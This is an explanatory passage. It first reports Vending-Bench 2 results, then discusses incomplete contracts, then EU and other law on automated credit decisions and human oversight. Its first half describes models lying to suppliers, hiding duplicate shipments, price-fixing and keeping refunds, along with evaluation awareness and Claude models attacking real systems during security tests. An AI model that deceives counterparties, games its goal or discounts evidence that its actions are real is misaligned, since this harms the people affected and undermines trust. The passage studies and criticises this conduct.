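A simulated shop makes comparisons fairer, since every model can be tested on the same year several times. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) introduced the first version, in which the better models usually made a profit. But every model had some runs that failed after it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order.

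Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version, gives a model $500 and a vending machine to run for one simulated year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The instructions state that only the model's bank balance at the end of the year counts.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives average results from September and describes how the models behaved. Some of the behaviour comes from a version of the benchmark in which several models compete at the same location.

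| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price-fixing in all six competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected price-fixing |

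Scores have risen fast. Grok 4.3, three versions before Grok 4.7, finished with $35. However, Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, roughly four times the best model's result. That figure is not the score of a person who played.

In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 lied to a new supplier about its previous distributor's prices, multiplying what it had paid by about 0.79 and claiming that the distributor had charged the lower amounts. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose.

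Unlike Claudius, which gave away too much, these models took too much. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, promised a customer a refund for an expired Snickers bar and then kept the money because "every dollar matters". The difference is probably due partly to how the goal was worded. Claudius was told to make profits, but its instructions left room for kindness, and its training as an assistant led it to be kind. The simulation's instructions make one number the only goal. A model that hides a duplicate shipment is following those instructions, though most owners would call it reward hacking.

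The results also contain evidence that models can supply judgment. Opus 5.5 considered price-fixing about thirty times and rejected it every time. GPT-6 Astra didn't lie and still made more money than any other model. But GPT-6 Sol, from the same family, lied, and Opus 5 joined in the price-fixing that Opus 5.5 rejected. An owner who relied on one model's judgment would have to test it again with every upgrade.

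Models do better on paid work when somebody else has defined the task. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* combines tests from finance, software and other fields. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led with 68.9%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 67.0% and GPT-6 Astra with 63.1%. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models must come up with their own business and run it for real customers. By early December, the 15 businesses on its page, which included a same-day printer of funeral programmes, had made 12 sales in total. Ten had sold nothing, and all 15 were losing money, with combined losses of $2,742. New businesses often start with losses, but so few sales suggest that the models had trouble finding something people wanted or telling people about it.

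### What fills the gaps in a contract

People have always had to give each other incomplete instructions. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare an AI system's objective to a contract. No contract covers every contingency, because the parties can't foresee everything, and writing down even what they can foresee would take too long.

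Suppose a contract requires a worker to carry boxes across a room, and a vase is in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker will walk round the vase because of shared norms about other people's property. If the two sides later disagree about a broken vase, a court can decide what the contract implied. But a robot that is rewarded only for delivering boxes will knock the vase over.

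A human shop manager whose contract requires only a profit is in the same position. Most managers know they shouldn't invent a rival's price list. Those who are tempted also know that the supplier might stop dealing with them, the owner might sack them, and a court might order them to pay damages.

Training, written procedures and human overseers could each play this part for a machine. Training can supply norms, as it did when Claudius refused to explain how to make harmful substances, but these norms seem to vary between models and with the wording of the goal. Written procedures help where people have already seen what goes wrong. Overseers can act somewhat like a court, as the employee who knew about onion futures did, but only if they happen to be reading the conversation.

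Penalties carry over less well. Claudius had no money of its own to lose, so its owner would pay any fine. This would give the owner a good reason to write better instructions, but usually only after the harm. Customers can also keep renegotiating with a machine in a way few human managers would tolerate, and Claudius was easy to mislead. During a vote on a name for the chief executive agent, an employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg". The employee then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", after a colleague. Claudius apparently confused naming the agent with choosing a chief executive, and announced that Mihir had won the job.

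Some human managers also lie to suppliers and fix prices, and society responds with laws against it rather than concluding that people can't run shops. A fair standard would be whether a model fills the gaps in its instructions about as well as a decent manager does. But the same model may run thousands of shops, so its faults could affect far more of them than one bad manager's would. Anthropic warns that agents built on similar models could all go wrong for similar reasons.

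### Mistaking a test for reality, and reality for a test

A model's norms may permit different behavior if it believes it is in a simulation, because deceiving a simulated supplier hurts nobody. Claude Fable 5.2 suspected throughout its simulated year in Vending-Bench 2 that it was being tested, and recalled details from the paper about the benchmark. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as test questions, and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. It came 12th, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model was right that it was being tested, but a manager who treated real suppliers this way would do just as badly.

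Such suspicions are common. In 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

It is more dangerous for a model to mistake a real setting for a simulation than the reverse. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued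 their tasks recklessly.

In terms of the two conditions, the models failed to classify the situation, and the payoffs depended almost entirely on that classification. Suppose an attack is worth 1 point if the target is simulated and does 1,000 points of harm if it is real. If the target is real with probability *p*, attacking is worthwhile only if (1 − *p*) > 1,000*p*, so *p* must be below about 0.1%. A model would need to be almost certain that it was in a simulation. Its instructions alone can't justify that much confidence, because the people who wrote them may be wrong. In its written principles for Claude, Anthropic advises the model "to behave as if the consequences may be real".

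But recognising the situation may not be enough. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, but the model attacked just as often. When the institute asked about such an attack separately, the model often answered that it would be harmful.

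## Credit scores and the law on solely automated decisions

A company in the European Union that lets a computer refuse somebody a loan may be breaking the law, even if its estimate of the risk is accurate. The relevant rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The leading case on Article 22 concerns SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to lenders.

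### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA uses the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics to predict whether someone will repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase data she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that the lenders made the decisions, not SCHUFA.

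A regulator rejected OQ's complaint, and a court in Wiesbaden then asked the EU's highest court how to read Article 22. The ruling, the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), sets out three conditions, all of which must hold for the article to apply:

1. There is a decision.
2. It rests solely on automated processing.
3. It has legal effects on a person or affects them "similarly significantly".

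SCHUFA's score met all three conditions. The Court of Justice read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability, and a computer had plainly produced the score. The effect was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, a bank refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the first time the Court of Justice had interpreted Article 22.

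The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bank would have to explain a score it hadn't calculated and usually couldn't explain. SCHUFA could explain the score but would have no duty to do so.

In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, SCHUFA supplied only a prediction, and the bank supplied the judgment and the action. The court treated the prediction as a decision because the bank acted on it almost mechanically. A score can therefore fall under Article 22 even if a bank clerk signs every refusal.

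The ruling doesn't set a numerical threshold for how heavily a lender must rely on a score before the score itself counts as a decision. Suppose two banks each receive 1,000 applications with poor scores. One refuses 985 of them, while the other asks for payslips, phones the applicants and refuses 700. The score clearly determines the outcome at the first bank and probably doesn't at the second, but a bank that refused 900 would be harder to classify. This is awkward for SCHUFA, because the legal status of its score depends on what its customers do with it.

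### Article 22, clause by clause

Under guidance that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human involvement keeps a decision from being "solely" automated only if it is more than a token gesture and comes from a person with the authority and competence to change the decision. Without this requirement, a company could easily get around the law by paying somebody to click "confirm" on each refusal.

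A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights, for example by ending a welfare payment. The regulation's preamble gives two examples of "similarly significant" effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The agent that runs the Stockholm café can therefore order tomatoes without human involvement, but Article 22 would apply if it rejected job applicants that way.

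The article allows such decisions in three situations:

- **Contract:** the decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person.
- **Law:** EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. The preamble mentions the detection of fraud and tax evasion.
- **Consent:** the person has explicitly agreed.

A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The court held that a law authorising automated decisions must guarantee the same rights. Such a law must also require sound statistical methods and measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. A company can base an automated decision on sensitive data, such as health, religion or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

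The court read Article 22 as a prohibition on these decisions that applies whether or not anyone objects, although the article's word "right" could suggest that people have to claim its protection. Under the court's reading, a company can't defend itself by pointing out that its customers never complained. Robodebt, by contrast, raised debts against people who hadn't replied.

For SCHUFA, the main question was whether German law authorised its scores. Germany had rules on how lenders could use a score, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that these rules properly covered producing one. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

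### What a refused customer can find out

OQ never learned how SCHUFA had weighted her data. A later Austrian case dealt with how much a company has to reveal. According to IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved".

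The Court of Justice of the EU's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) then clarified what that phrase requires. The customer can ask for a concise and intelligible account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (quoted by the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen). The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. A complex formula isn't enough, but the judges suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

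Suppose a score starts at 600, loses 40 points for each missed payment and gains 2 for each year at the same address. The cut-off is 550. A woman with two missed payments and five years at her address scores

600 − 2 × 40 + 5 × 2 = 530

and the company refuses her. With one missed payment she would have scored 570 and passed. If she knows this, she can check the two payments and may discover that one belongs to somebody with the same name. But she still can't tell whether 40 points is a sensible penalty, or whether the score predicts unpaid bills at all. To find that out, someone would need the records of many customers.

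According to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025), a company that responds to such a request by claiming a trade secret must disclose the information to a court or supervisory authority, which then decides how much the customer may see.

### Why an accurate system can be illegal

Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't set a maximum error rate for solely automated decisions. If a credit agency misjudges only 2% of applicants but hasn't asked for consent and has no applicable law or contract to rely on, its decisions are illegal. An agency that misjudges 15% may be deciding legally if it has everyone's explicit consent and meets the GDPR's other requirements.

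Those requirements offer some protection against bad systems, since personal data must be accurate and the preamble calls for appropriate statistical methods. But neither sets a minimum level of performance, whereas the trial of the eye-screening system IDx-DR did.

Article 22 shares only one axis with Dhar's map of decisions. Its phrase "similarly significant" is a rough measure of how much an error can harm the person concerned, but nothing in the article corresponds to predictability. Its restriction also applies regardless of whether people would decide any better. If a bank's staff misjudge 10% of applicants and its program misjudges 5%, barring the program doubles the number of mistakes.

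There is still good reason to regulate more than accuracy. Someone wrongly refused by a program with a 5% error rate needs a way to get the mistake corrected. The safeguards in Article 22 address what that person can do about the decision, while the two conditions for full automation concern how well a machine will decide across many cases.

### The rules in late 2026

Lawmakers disagree about whether to start from a ban or from permission:

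| Rules | Starting point | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Banned unless one of three exceptions applies | In force, with changes under negotiation |
| Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Mostly allowed, with safeguards | In force since February 2026 |
| California's privacy regulations | Allowed with notice and, usually, a right to opt out | Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027 |
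| EU AI Act | High-risk systems need human oversight | Main duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 |

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would have replaced the "right not to be subject to" automated decisions with a statement that companies may make them in the same three situations. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected to the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS, also wanted to keep the prohibition, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. In their own press release, they asked for clarification to make the changes "meaningful and legally sound" (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

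The member states' governments took the same side. In an April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the Council of the EU keeps the structure of a prohibition with limited exemptions. Its May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restores the word "right".

The May draft makes one practical change, which the Commission had also proposed. At present, a customer can argue that an automated refusal isn't "necessary" for a contract because an employee could have read the application. Under the draft, a company could use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. If several automated methods worked equally well, the company would have to choose the least intrusive. The change would make it much easier for an online lender to automate its loan decisions, even though the article would still be worded like a ban.

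None of this is law yet. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks can begin once the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

Britain's 2025 Act replaced the country's version of Article 22 and kept the near-ban only for decisions that use sensitive data. For other significant decisions, a company no longer needs one of the three exceptions, but it must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if no human has "meaningful" involvement in it.

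California's regulations cover significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, jobs, education and healthcare. They define human involvement more precisely than the European rules do. The person involved must know how to interpret the machine's output, must analyse it along with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. A business generally doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result. But a case like OQ's might fall outside these rules, because California's privacy law exempts much of the data that federal laws on banking and credit reports already cover.

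The EU AI Act, which regulates how companies build and run AI systems, lists credit scoring as high-risk but not the detection of financial fraud. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output, stop them, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that EU governments and the European Parliament agreed in May 2026 to postpone these duties. They will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

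### Whether human reviewers catch mistakes

All these laws rely on people to correct machines. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people mostly can't do what such policies expect. People struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong and often override correct outputs.

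An experiment with mammograms shows how strongly wrong advice can affect even trained people. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The radiologists gave the correct rating in the following share of cases:

| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
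|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group was wrong more than half the time after a bad suggestion. These radiologists could see the scan for themselves, whereas a loan officer may see little besides the score.

In an experiment about bail, Green and Chen (2019) found that members of the public predicted defendants' behaviour less accurately than a risk score did, even when they could see the score. Participants were also poor at judging their own accuracy and the score's. Most of the real judges who could override an algorithm also did worse than the algorithm.

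Other studies are more encouraging. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, and found no general tendency to trust an algorithm more than a human expert. The participants in the third experiment were civil servants. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff who screened reports of child neglect in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. They had heard the callers and could look up the family's records, so they had evidence that didn't depend on the score.

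Whether review reduces errors depends on how often the machine is wrong as well as on the reviewer. Let *e* be the share of decisions the machine gets wrong, *d* the share of those errors that a reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*ed* > (1 − *e*)*w*

Suppose a bank's program refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the wrong refusals fixes 20. If the same reviewer also overturns 3% of the 950 correct refusals, that adds about 29 errors, so the bank ends up with about 59 errors instead of 50. Review is harder to benefit from when the program is more accurate, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions to overturn by mistake.

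Green also objects that the promise of human review makes it easier to adopt a bad system. Officials can defend a poor algorithm by saying that a person will catch its mistakes, then blame that person when it goes wrong. Green wants agencies to show that using the algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works in practice, then submit the plan to public review before adopting it.

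### What an appeal adds

Accuracy isn't the only reason to involve a person. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that people in automated systems can also give reasons, treat those affected with dignity and take responsibility. A woman who loses her appeal over a loan has at least put her case to somebody who had to answer it. That has some value even if the reviewer never improves a decision, but only if the reviewer has the time and authority to change the result.

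Appeals can also reduce errors where routine review doesn't, because people who have been wrongly refused are more likely to appeal. Suppose that, of the same 1,000 refusals, only 30 of the 50 people wrongly refused appeal, along with 95 of the other 950. The same reviewer then corrects 12 errors and makes about 3. This leaves the bank with 41 errors after 125 reviews, compared with 59 after reviewing all 1,000 cases. The reviewer may also do better on appeal, because the applicant can supply a payslip or proof of payment that the program never had.

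But in this example, 20 of the people wrongly refused never appeal. Some may not know that a computer refused them, and others may assume it was right. Even when appeals succeed, a faulty calculation can stay in use for everyone else, as happened under Robodebt.
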